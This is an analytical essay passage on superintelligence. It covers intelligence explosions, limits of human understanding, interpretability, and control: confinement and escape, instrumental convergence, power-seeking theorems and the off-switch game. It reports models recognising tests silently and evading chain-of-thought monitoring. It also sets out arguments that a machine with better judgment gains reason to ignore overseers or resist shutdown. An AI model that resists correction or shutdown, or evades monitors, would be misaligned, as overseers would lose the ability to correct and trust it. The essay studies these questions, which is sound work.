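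AI therefore seems to help most with well-defined problems whose results are easy to check, and to be less reliable at the rest of research. If that continues, it will probably produce a spurt of progress. Suppose that training a model takes two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the compute for that step to nothing, the total only halves, and then progress stops until somebody improves the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts. They also think that AI's progress in software and mathematics could accelerate while its less well-defined abilities, which matter more to the wider economy, lag behind.

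AI researchers were divided before most of these measurements existed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey about the argument that technological progress could become more than ten times as fast in under five years once AI does nearly all research. The median respondent gave a 41 to 60 percent chance that the argument was broadly correct, as in surveys since 2016. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Those at the companies see more of the evidence but also have more reason to believe in what they are building.

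### An explosion that includes people

Good imagined a single machine that designs its successor. In the *Science* article *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that this picture is wrong because intelligence is social. In their view, the explosion is "already here" and consists of many minds working together. They see a society even inside a single *reasoning model*, a language model that works through a problem before it answers, because it debates with itself. Their other examples are teams of people and machines, and AI agents that split into copies and collaborate. They assume that intelligence will become radically more powerful, and ask whether people will build the institutions to go with it.

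Burtsev's model supports part of this. Suppose two rival companies copy and hire from each other, and each improvement at either company leads to 0.6 of a further improvement there and 0.6 at the other. If either company worked alone, its gains would fade because each improvement would lead to less than one more. With both companies, each improvement leads to 1.2 more, so the gains amplify themselves. An explosion could therefore happen across a whole industry without any one machine or company causing it, and a study of a single company could miss it.

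The social picture is a less convincing reason to think that people would keep up. Today's teams include people because machines still fail at many tasks and because people own the machines and decide what they work on. If machines learned to do the research that people still do, and to do it better than people, the society of minds could keep growing while people contributed less and less to it.

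## Whether people could understand a superintelligence

If machines took over AI research, people might find themselves working beside systems whose ideas they could not follow. The familiar picture goes further and holds that people could not understand a superintelligence at all. This can mean four different things:

- *Unpredictable acts.* People cannot tell in advance what the machine will do.
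- *Obscure reasons.* People see what the machine did but cannot follow why it was a good choice.
- *Unreadable workings.* People cannot work out from the machine's parameters and internal activity how it produces its behaviour.
- *Closed thoughts.* People could never grasp some of its thoughts, however much time, teaching and help they had.

Closed thoughts would be a permanent limit. The other three problems could exist this year and be gone in ten.

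A chess engine shows how acts can be unpredictable when their outcome is not. If a grandmaster could predict every move of a much stronger engine, the grandmaster could play those moves and be just as strong. Some of the moves must therefore come as a surprise. But the result is easy to forecast with the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

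Here *d* is the engine's rating minus its opponent's. A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a lead of 800 points, the engine should score 0.99 per game on average.

This forecast depends on knowing the engine's goal. Someone who did not know whether the engine was trying to win or lose could predict a lopsided game but not the winner. Similarly, people could expect a superintelligence to achieve its goal, but this would help them only if they knew what the goal was.

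Chess also shows how the other meanings differ. Deep Blue's designers could explain the rules they gave it for judging positions, but they had to run it to find out its move. Commentators can usually explain an engine's move once they see where it leads, but in some endgames they cannot. Computers have solved every position with seven or fewer pieces, and in one of them the winner needs more than 500 moves. Even strong players see no plan in most of these moves, and the only known reason for them is that an exhaustive calculation found nothing quicker.

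### The case for closed thoughts

Vinge admitted that he could not describe what would follow the first superhuman minds. Roden quotes him as saying, "I have only analogies to point to: The rise of humankind." As Roden explains the analogy, a rat or an ape cannot form the detailed beliefs that people have about justice, number theory or public transport. If a superintelligence is as far beyond people as people are beyond rats, people have no better prospect of understanding it than rats have of understanding people.

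Roden also compares the singularity with Immanuel Kant's "thing-in-itself", meaning reality apart from any way of perceiving it. People cannot represent the thing-in-itself to themselves, just as, on Vinge's account, they cannot foresee the future after the singularity. The comparison exposes a weakness in Vinge's position. If "singularity" simply means the point where forecasts fail, then by definition nobody can foresee what comes next, and we learn nothing about real machines.

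The analogy with rats and number theory shows that one mind can be closed to another's concepts, but a single case doesn't establish that a superintelligence's concepts would be closed to people. Unlike rats, people can ask what something means, and a machine that learned from human writing could try to answer. Vinge's defenders can reply that rats don't notice what they are missing, so people would not notice either.

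The philosopher Colin McGinn gives a more general argument in "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989). He calls a mind *cognitively closed* to a property if it has no way of forming a concept of that property. Monkeys can grasp things that rats cannot, and people can grasp things that monkeys cannot. Human minds evolved too, so McGinn sees no reason to expect them to be able to grasp everything. A property that human minds cannot grasp would still be an ordinary part of nature, and another kind of mind might understand it easily.

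McGinn's main example was whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. People know their own consciousness through introspection and brains through observation, but neither method reveals both. He argued that reasoning from observations of the brain would only ever lead to more physical concepts, so a theory linking the brain to consciousness exists, but people can't grasp it.

That last step is doubtful, because physicists have used mathematics to reach concepts very unlike anything they observed, such as quantum states. And even if McGinn is right about consciousness, the things people would most want to understand about a superintelligence, such as its plans, might not involve any concepts that humans cannot grasp.

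### The case against

The physicist David Deutsch holds nearly the opposite view. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be explained. He compares people to computers. A simple calculator does only a few things, but a machine with a certain small set of basic operations can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks that people crossed a similar threshold when they became able to create new explanations. In his view, apes never crossed it and there is no higher threshold, so a superintelligence could not exceed people's understanding in the way that people exceed apes'. It might think faster and remember more, but people can add speed and memory with technology.

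The comparison doesn't establish as much as Deutsch needs. With enough paper and time, a person could carry out every step of a superintelligence's program by hand and, like the person in Searle's Chinese room, have no idea what it meant. So being able to run any program doesn't mean being able to understand any thought. Better evidence for Deutsch's view is that people evolved to live by hunting and gathering, yet came to understand what happens inside stars. Human understanding reaches much further than evolution required, though past successes can't prove that it has no limit.

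An explanation that people could understand in principle might also take longer than a lifetime to read. If a superintelligence needed ten billion words to explain an idea fully, somebody who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would take about 228 years to finish. Deutsch could answer that a faster brain would solve this problem, but a reader with such a brain would be a transhuman, or perhaps no longer human at all.

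Roden reaches a similar conclusion. He calls a being that no human could ever understand a "radical alien". He argues that if one existed, the inability to understand it would be an essential property of humans, one that no human could lack. Since he sees no reason to believe in essential properties, he concludes that there is nothing humans could not understand in principle.

The argument works against a limit that would bind every possible human, however altered, but it doesn't show that existing people have no limits. No human essence fixes how high people can jump, yet nobody can jump over a house. Roden largely accepts this, since he allows that people might be unable to understand posthuman thinking unless they were altered in an equivalent way. He adds that the technology that made posthumans might also make go-betweens, such as beings who could think both in sentences and in some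 posthuman format.

In his later work, Roden gives a reason to expect people to understand less. He considers a "hyperplastic" agent, which can change any detail of its own structure, and assumes that nobody can infer mental states from physical ones. On that assumption, the agent could never work out what it would believe or want after a change. It would therefore have no use for the concepts of belief and desire, and people who relied on those concepts could not interpret it.

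This inference is weak because a concept that is useless to the agent could still be useful to observers. A chess engine has no concept of wanting to win, but people still predict it well by treating it as if it wanted to. The agent might also learn the effects of a change to itself by testing it on a copy. Roden's case is stronger if the agent changes its aims so often that no description stays true for long.

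Deutsch and Roden have the stronger argument about what people could understand in principle, mainly because they allow for help from machines and changes to people themselves. But some thoughts are probably beyond unaltered people with ordinary lifespans.

### Whether people could know in advance

Even if posthumans turned out to be intelligible, people might be unable to say anything useful about them beforehand. Roden thinks their appearance would be a case of *diachronic emergence*, an idea he takes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A property is diachronically emergent if it results from a process that takes time and nobody can infer it from the starting state, so people can discover it only by letting the process run.

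Roden argues that emergence would prevent people from predicting what posthumans are like only until the first case, and that it doesn't imply that what emerges will be alien. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to a few fixed rules, illustrates both points. One pattern of five live cells, the R-pentomino, keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles into stable and repeating shapes. Nobody could see this by looking at the five cells, but anybody who has run the pattern once knows what it will do next time, and every step is easy to follow.

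He gives two reasons for expecting emergence here. First, very different technologies could produce a disconnection, so we can't infer what the resulting beings would be like from the idea of disconnection alone. Second, only a working prototype can prove for certain that a hypothetical technology can work. He concludes that people could learn the morally important facts about posthumans only by making them or becoming them.

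This is plausible, but people can sometimes predict how something new will behave. In 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago calculated how the first nuclear reactor would behave before they started it. They could do this because they had a theory of the process and could measure it as they built. So how far Roden is right about AI depends on whether its developers have a comparable theory.

### Models that developers grow

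OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that people do not fully understand current AI systems, which are "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times, adjusting the model's parameters slightly each time, and the result is a system that nobody planned in detail. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside it, as neuroscientists do in brains, but no description that people fully understand captures how the whole system works. Pachocki calls large training runs experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them, and he says the results become harder to interpret as models improve. He also says there is no satisfactory theory of *generalisation*, meaning how a model will apply what it learned to new situations.

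OpenAI has relied mainly on a different source of understanding, the *chain of thought*, which is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The company rewards models for good outcomes and tries not to reward or punish the written reasoning. A model then has no direct incentive in training to keep bad intentions out of the text, and people or other programs can read it for signs of trouble. Pachocki says that OpenAI's ability to rely on this is steadily diminishing, and he gives three reasons:

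1. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AI systems and the use of tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so the reasoning is no longer cleanly separate from text that training shapes.
2. Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
3. Models can do more without writing any reasoning down.

Other evidence supports the third reason. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

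All three reasons make it harder to follow a model's reasoning, and therefore to predict what it will do. None of them suggests that people could not understand its thoughts. A manager who stops receiving written reports loses access to the staff's thinking, but that thinking may be no harder to understand than before. Pachocki himself says the problems may be solvable, for example by training monitors that also have access to a model's internal activity.

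Huxiu's Chinese commentary *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026; roughly "We must not let Silicon Valley's talk of braking AI frighten us") accuses Pachocki of turning a gap in present knowledge into a claim that AI is unknowable in principle. It points out that people choose the data, the training objective and the optimiser, and decide when to stop. The distinction between what is unknown now and what is unknowable is a good one, but the accusation is unfair, since Pachocki hopes for repairs and thinks that more powerful AI might help to develop the missing theory. Choosing the training objective also doesn't tell developers what a model has learned.

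### Reading a network from the inside

*Interpretability* research tries to explain how neural networks work by examining their parameters and internal activity. Anthropic's team long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully by breaking them into parts that people could interpret and describing how those parts interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that over the past year the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team had already turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

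Two leading teams have stopped trying to find a complete explanation. This is good evidence that such an explanation is not close, but it does little to show that one is impossible. Anthropic changed course partly because models had misbehaved in real incidents and the company urgently needed to find out why.

One of the newer methods translates a language model's internal activity into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model being studied. The first copy receives a list of numbers recording the model's internal state at one moment and describes that state in words. The second copy tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the recovered numbers are close to the originals, so a description that left out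 everything important would score badly.

This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so in principle the two copies could develop a private code. In practice, the descriptions became more informative as training went on. When the researchers audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they used the method to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention this in its output, and other methods supported the finding. A concept that no human language can express would be harder to detect, because the description might contain only the nearest familiar idea, and readers could easily mistake that for the whole thought.

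Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, is more hopeful about explaining networks directly. Researchers had long thought that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. The most famous example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most such mixtures have a history that people can understand. For example, one neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

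In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activity) have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are unexplained. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He calls his essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that outsiders cannot tell whether the techniques work on the leading companies' models, because their designs are secret.

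If Cammarata is right, the parts of a network are much easier to understand than most researchers believed. Understanding the whole network is a further task, just as someone can know what every word in a contract means and still miss what it commits them to.

### Solved but not understood

Mathematicians face a version of this problem because AI systems give them answers faster than they can absorb them. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration, which is given in full in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) reports that AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems a week earlier. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

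The medallists say mathematicians normally come to understand a solution by discussing it, simplifying it, connecting it with earlier ideas and finally writing a textbook account that a student can follow. AI companies often rush to announce solutions before anyone has isolated the new methods or written them up properly. The medallists fear that large numbers of statements marked true or false could damage mathematics.

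The medallists are complaining about reasons that nobody has yet had time to follow. Their complaint isn't evidence that people can't understand those reasons, and they seem to assume that people can, since they want mathematicians to develop AI's ideas and teach them. But if machines kept producing proofs faster than people could digest them, the backlog would grow forever, even though people could understand any one proof in it.

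In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that the standard of understanding has always changed. Many people contributed to the proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. It is thousands of pages long, and no individual can fully absorb it. Nguyen thinks it may also take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces. He is right that a community can understand more than any of its members. But people wrote every part of the classification, so somebody understood each part at the time, which need not be true of a machine's proof.

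### Checking instead of understanding

For some purposes, people don't need to understand where a result came from. In 1903, the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Finding the factors was very hard, but anyone can check them with one long multiplication, without knowing how Cole found them. Similarly, the proof assistant Lean checks that every step of a proof follows from the rules, so people only have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. They can then rely on the theorem even if they cannot follow the argument.

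Checking a superintelligence's answers works when people can state exactly what they want and an answer is much easier to check than to find. It works less well for a drug whose side effects might appear after twenty years, or for an economic plan that a country can try only once.

It also works badly for judging the source itself. Pachocki wants to build an automated AI researcher to help with alignment, and Huxiu's commentator objects that he would be using something he doesn't understand to solve the problem of not understanding it. The commentator concedes that scientists have previously used tools they did not understand. People could check some of such a researcher's work. For instance, they could test a new monitoring method by training a model to misbehave and seeing whether the method detects it, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with theirs. But this kind of test could not show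 that a new model would behave well in every situation it might meet.

A model with a true failure rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of passing *n* independent tests without a failure. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 3,000 passed tests with no failures are barely enough to rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand with 95 percent confidence. They cannot rule out a rate of one in two thousand, at which a system that makes a million decisions a day would fail about 500 times a day.

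Even this calculation holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised a test without saying so, and a model that can do this might behave better in tests than in real use. People would then need some ability to read the model's inner workings to know whether they could trust the test results.

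## Whether people could control a superintelligence

People can switch off a machine that they don't understand, provided that they notice the danger in time and the machine doesn't prevent them. The fifth claim in the familiar picture is that a superintelligence would prevent them. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describe two camps of experts who expect superintelligence soon but disagree about this claim. One camp assumes that the builders will keep control, and so it worries about which country builds the machine first. The other expects the builders to lose control, whoever they are. (People might also give up control gradually and without any conflict, but that is a question about dependence.)

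### Confinement

In his 2014 book, Bostrom distinguished limiting what a superintelligence can do from giving it acceptable goals. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) lists his ways of limiting a machine's abilities. Its owners could isolate it, run it on inferior hardware, make it depend on rewards they hand out, or set tripwires that shut it down if it becomes too dangerous.

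Vinge had rejected isolation in 1993. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, had proposed keeping superhuman machines behind physical barriers or built-in rules so that people could examine and safely use their results. Vinge replied that his fast-thinking prisoner would have almost two years to prepare his next request if his masters took one minute to consider the last. Physical barriers wouldn't protect the masters if they followed his advice. They would be safe if they ignored all of it, but then they would have no reason to keep him.

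People could confine a superintelligence more tightly than Vinge's analogy of a prisoner and his masters assumes. They could limit how much it says. Twenty yes-or-no answers allow only about a million different messages, while a page of 3,000 characters allows more than 10^900, if each character carries about one bit. They could ask only for mathematical proofs and check them with the proof assistant Lean. They could also erase its memory after each answer, so that it couldn't carry a plan between conversations, or use other fast machines to guard it. These measures would make escape much harder, but they would also rule out most of the work people want a superintelligence to do, such as running a company or developing a drug.

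Vinge objected to built-in rules as well. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition between people would favour the more dangerous machines. The behaviour of AI companies since then supports him. They have connected their models to the internet and let them write and run programs, because an agent that can act is more useful than one that only answers questions.

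But competition doesn't always reward the least restricted product. An airline wouldn't profit from skipping inspections, because a regulator would ground its planes and passengers would avoid it after a crash. Vinge's argument is strongest when no authority regulates all the competitors and the harm comes too late to affect sales. Those conditions describe AI fairly well in 2026, but governments could change them.

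### Goals and the means to them

Confinement would matter less if the machine had no reason to resist its owners. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses two theses to argue that it probably would have such a reason, whatever its purpose.

The *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A machine with a great deal of this skill might use it only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational in some sense, but he could still be a superb planner. The thesis is about what is possible, not how likely any particular goal is.

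The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. An agent has a reason to survive, even if it puts no value on survival itself, because surviving lets it keep working towards its goal. As Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. An agent also has a reason to stop people from changing its goals, because with different goals it would no longer work towards its present ones. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro called such tendencies "basic drives". Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because people can pursue an instrumental goal, such as filing a tax return, without having a drive to do it.

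The claim about preserving goals is less secure than it looks. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer wants what it has stopped pursuing. But even if accepting new goals is rational, resisting them might be rational too, so people would still need to know which the machine would do.

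### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to put the convergence thesis on a mathematical footing. They model an agent in a world with a fixed number of states, like the positions in a video game. A *reward function* gives every state a number, and an *optimal policy* is a rule of action that collects as much reward as possible over time. They define the power of a state *s* as the agent's ability to collect future reward from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

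power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*. R(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which Turner and colleagues subtract because the agent can no longer affect it. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

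Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent stays in one state forever, so its power is 0.5. An agent that can settle in the better of two states has a power of about 0.67, because the larger of two such numbers averages two-thirds. If it can choose from nine states, its power is 0.9.

The theorem is about shuffling the rewards among the states. In a game where the agent can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, there are 24 ways to assign the rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, so staying on is better in the other 18, or three-quarters. Turner and colleagues proved that in worlds with certain symmetries, at least half of the shuffles of any reward function favour keeping options open. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli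 raised the share to at least three-quarters for avoiding shutdown in a small example world. They add that in Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die at once.

This is a theorem about optimal behaviour in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. Real systems learn their behaviour and are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say nobody yet has a formal account of when power-seeking disempowers other agents. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that Turner has since argued that trained systems don't optimise reward at all.

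Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the shuffling. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states in which the agent can only count sheep and from which it can never return. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the world, so by the same theorem, most shuffles favour going there. If real agents would go there, designers could easily remove the danger. If real agents would instead notice that Dreamland's states are much alike and not favour it, then counting states is a poor way to predict their behaviour.

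Thorstad also doubts that real goals come from anything like a shuffle. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and that preference is no accident. Training also pushes a machine towards some goals and away from others. Both objections are convincing. The theorem shows that people shouldn't expect an arbitrary goal to make shutdown attractive, but they can learn little from it about the goals of a particular trained machine.

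### How much power a machine would want

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the convergence thesis by asking whether a superintelligent agent with randomly selected desires would be more likely than chance to choose certain kinds of action. He finds a bias towards actions that leave less to chance, actions that preserve the agent's desires, and actions that give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources. An agent whose only goal was to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, for example, would only delay the delivery by gathering resources.

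Gallow and Thorstad both criticise the step from "power would be useful" to "the agent will pursue power". Gallow would find a billion dollars useful, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. Thorstad has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The prediction of catastrophe also requires that the machine want so much power that it permanently disempowers humanity to get it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state may seek power without obliterating competing countries, because it may give some weight to the people who live in those countries.

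These replies seriously weaken the argument that almost any superintelligence would try to take over the world, but they do less to show that people would keep control. A machine that quietly avoided correction whenever it would interfere with its work would be out of control to that extent, even if it had no larger goals. Bostrom's argument gives a fairly good reason to expect this of machines with long-running goals, unless designers prevent it. The argument is weaker for a machine that finishes its task in a second, which has little to gain from survival.

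### Whether a program can check for harm

Nobody would have to guess at a machine's motives if a reliable test could show, before anyone ran it, that it would do no harm. Alfonseca and colleagues, whose paper appeared in a journal in 2021, proved that no procedure can do this for every program. They rely on Alan Turing's result that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. The proof goes as follows:

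1. Suppose there were a program called Harm that always determined correctly whether a given program would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation, where it can't affect anyone, and then does something that harms people.
3. The new program reaches its harmful step only if *T* stops. It therefore harms people if and only if *T* stops.
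4. Harm could then determine whether any program stops. Turing proved that this is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

The proof is valid, but people need to judge only the programs they intend to run, not every program. They can still tell, for example, that a program that prints the number 7 and stops is harmless. The theorem also allows a cautious checker that approves a program only if it finds a proof that the program is safe. Such a checker would never approve a harmful program, though it would reject many harmless ones.

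Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, develop this reply. They propose that engineers build AI systems from components proved acceptable and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof. They also describe a filter in which a function called a judge checks each output, and the system replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. If the model always stops, the filtered system can never produce an output that the judge rejects.

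Loops can break this guarantee. Operators make a language model stop by limiting the length of its answer, but a program that runs the model as an agent may call it endlessly. A judge that approves each answer separately may also miss harm that the actions cause only in combination. Melo and colleagues therefore want the whole agent, not just the model inside it, to reach a final state after a limited number of steps.

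Alfonseca and colleagues reject restricted programs as a solution. Engineers can verify software for jobs such as train scheduling, but a superintelligence that helped with epidemics or poverty would take in the state of the whole world, which is far beyond what present methods can verify. This is a good practical objection but no longer a mathematical proof. Nobody knows how to define harm precisely enough to write a program that judges it. But people often manage without proof of safety, and Alfonseca and colleagues note that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a nuclear war.

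The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks that getting by without guarantees of control over a superintelligence would be fatal. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analyse his reasoning in *Why They Disagree*, a study of podcast interviews about AI risk. Yampolskiy compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a single bug. Small risks do add up, since a 1 percent chance of irreversible failure each year leaves only about a 37 percent chance of avoiding it for a hundred years.

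Permanent control doesn't require zero risk, though, as long as the risk keeps falling. If the risk started at 1 percent a year and halved every ten years, control would have about an 82 percent chance of never failing. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who considers the danger exaggerated, expects something like this because people have always developed countermeasures to new technologies. According to Koçak and colleagues, LeCun and Yampolskiy agree about what current AI can do and that human extinction would be unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI will gain new abilities and whether people could recover from a failure.

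### Goals that nobody chose

Developers train today's leading models rather than assembling them from proven components. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that training gives developers no way to choose a machine's goals. Many different goals could produce behaviour that scores equally well in training, so developers can't tell from the scores which of those goals a model has.

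Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. Ancestors who sought out energy-rich food had more surviving children, so people evolved a taste for sweetness rather than a desire for energy itself. Once they had the technology, they invented sweeteners without calories. Similarly, a machine trained to be helpful might come to want something that merely accompanied helpfulness during training, and might later find a way to get it without people.

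Even simple AI systems can acquire goals their developers did not intend. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and also acquired the goal of collecting keys. When researchers put it in a place with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. The researchers could see the mistake and try again. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that a superintelligence would hide its goals until nobody could stop it, so its developers would have to get everything right on the first attempt. They conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die, and they call for a worldwide halt.

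The best reply is that developers, unlike evolution, have an aim and can examine a model at every stage, correct it and train it in a wide range of situations. Thorstad expects mistakes like the one with the keys to become rarer as training becomes broader, because language models understand human purposes well. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. When he suggested giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

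A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do with real power. A model could also understand what people want without aiming for it, as a swindler does. But current models do what their users ask in a very wide range of situations, which would be surprising if training produced goals almost at random.

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore give a good reason to expect some mismatch between the goals developers intend and the ones they get. But for extinction to be nearly certain, the mismatch would also have to be large, developers would have to miss or ignore it, and the machine would have to be able to defeat everyone who tried to correct it, including people with powerful machines of their own.

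### Limited services and limited power

Drexler later proposed an alternative to locking up a superintelligence. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that people could build AI as many services, each with a limited task and limited time and resources, rather than as a single agent with plans for the world. One service might translate documents, another design chips, and others improve the rest. Together they could do whatever a superintelligent agent could do. People could use one service to criticise another's work, and could replace any that failed.

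Drexler's plan avoids much of the convergence argument, which applies mainly to agents with long-term goals. Its weakness is that customers also want agents that can carry out long projects by themselves, and AI companies now sell them. A program can also turn a limited model into an agent with no clear limit, as in the loops that Melo and colleagues describe. Drexler gives good reason to think that people could have most of the benefits of superintelligence without a superintelligent agent, but he can't guarantee that they will be satisfied with that.

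Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a related distinction in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) between *capability*, which is what a system can do, and *power*, which is its ability to change the world around it. A brilliant adviser with no money, staff or keys has great capability but little power. They would therefore control AI largely by limiting the access people give it. Familiar methods include granting each program only the permissions it needs, monitoring and auditing what it does, and installing circuit breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. They expect organisations to hand over important decisions slowly, waiting for evidence that the systems are reliable.

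A capable program doesn't automatically have power over people, but it can use its capabilities to gain power. The AI agents that found security flaws in the Linux kernel were helping to repair them, but an agent with the same skill could use such flaws to gain unauthorized access. Its success would depend partly on whether the defenders' machines found the flaws first. People also hand over power willingly when it saves them work, as AI companies did when they let models write most of their code.

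### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell wants to give machines a reason to accept correction. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. They would start out unsure what those preferences are and learn about them from people's behaviour. If somebody reached for the off switch, such a machine would have evidence that it was about to do something wrong.

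Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, on which Russell was a co-author, had already turned this idea into a simple game. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know whether the person it serves would like the result. It has three choices:

- *Act at once*, without giving the person a chance to intervene.
- *Defer*, by proposing the action and letting the person either allow it or switch the robot off.
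- *Switch itself off*, which is worth 0.

Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to the person and 0.4 to it being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. A person who never makes mistakes would allow the action if it was good and stop it if it was bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot does better by leaving its off switch alone, even though it places no value on obedience itself.

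People do make mistakes, however. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. The value of deferring is then:

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

If the person is wrong 10 percent of the time, deferring to her is worth 5. If she is wrong 40 percent of the time, deferring is worth 2, the same as acting at once. Above 40 percent, the robot serves her better by ignoring her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch.

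The same calculation works for a more confident robot. If it thinks the action is good with probability *p*, where *p* is at least 0.5, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and deferring is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. Deferring is better only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, that is, if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a faultless person | Deferring stops paying when the person's error rate exceeds |
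|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 2 | 6 | 40 percent |
| 90 percent | 8 | 9 | 10 percent |
| 99 percent | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1 percent |

In this game, a machine therefore loses its reason to let its overseers overrule it once its judgment is better than theirs. That is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to control a superintelligence this way. If the machine is right more often than people are, ignoring them also gives them better results on average. But people can't easily tell whether a machine that is 99 percent confident is also right 99 percent of the time.

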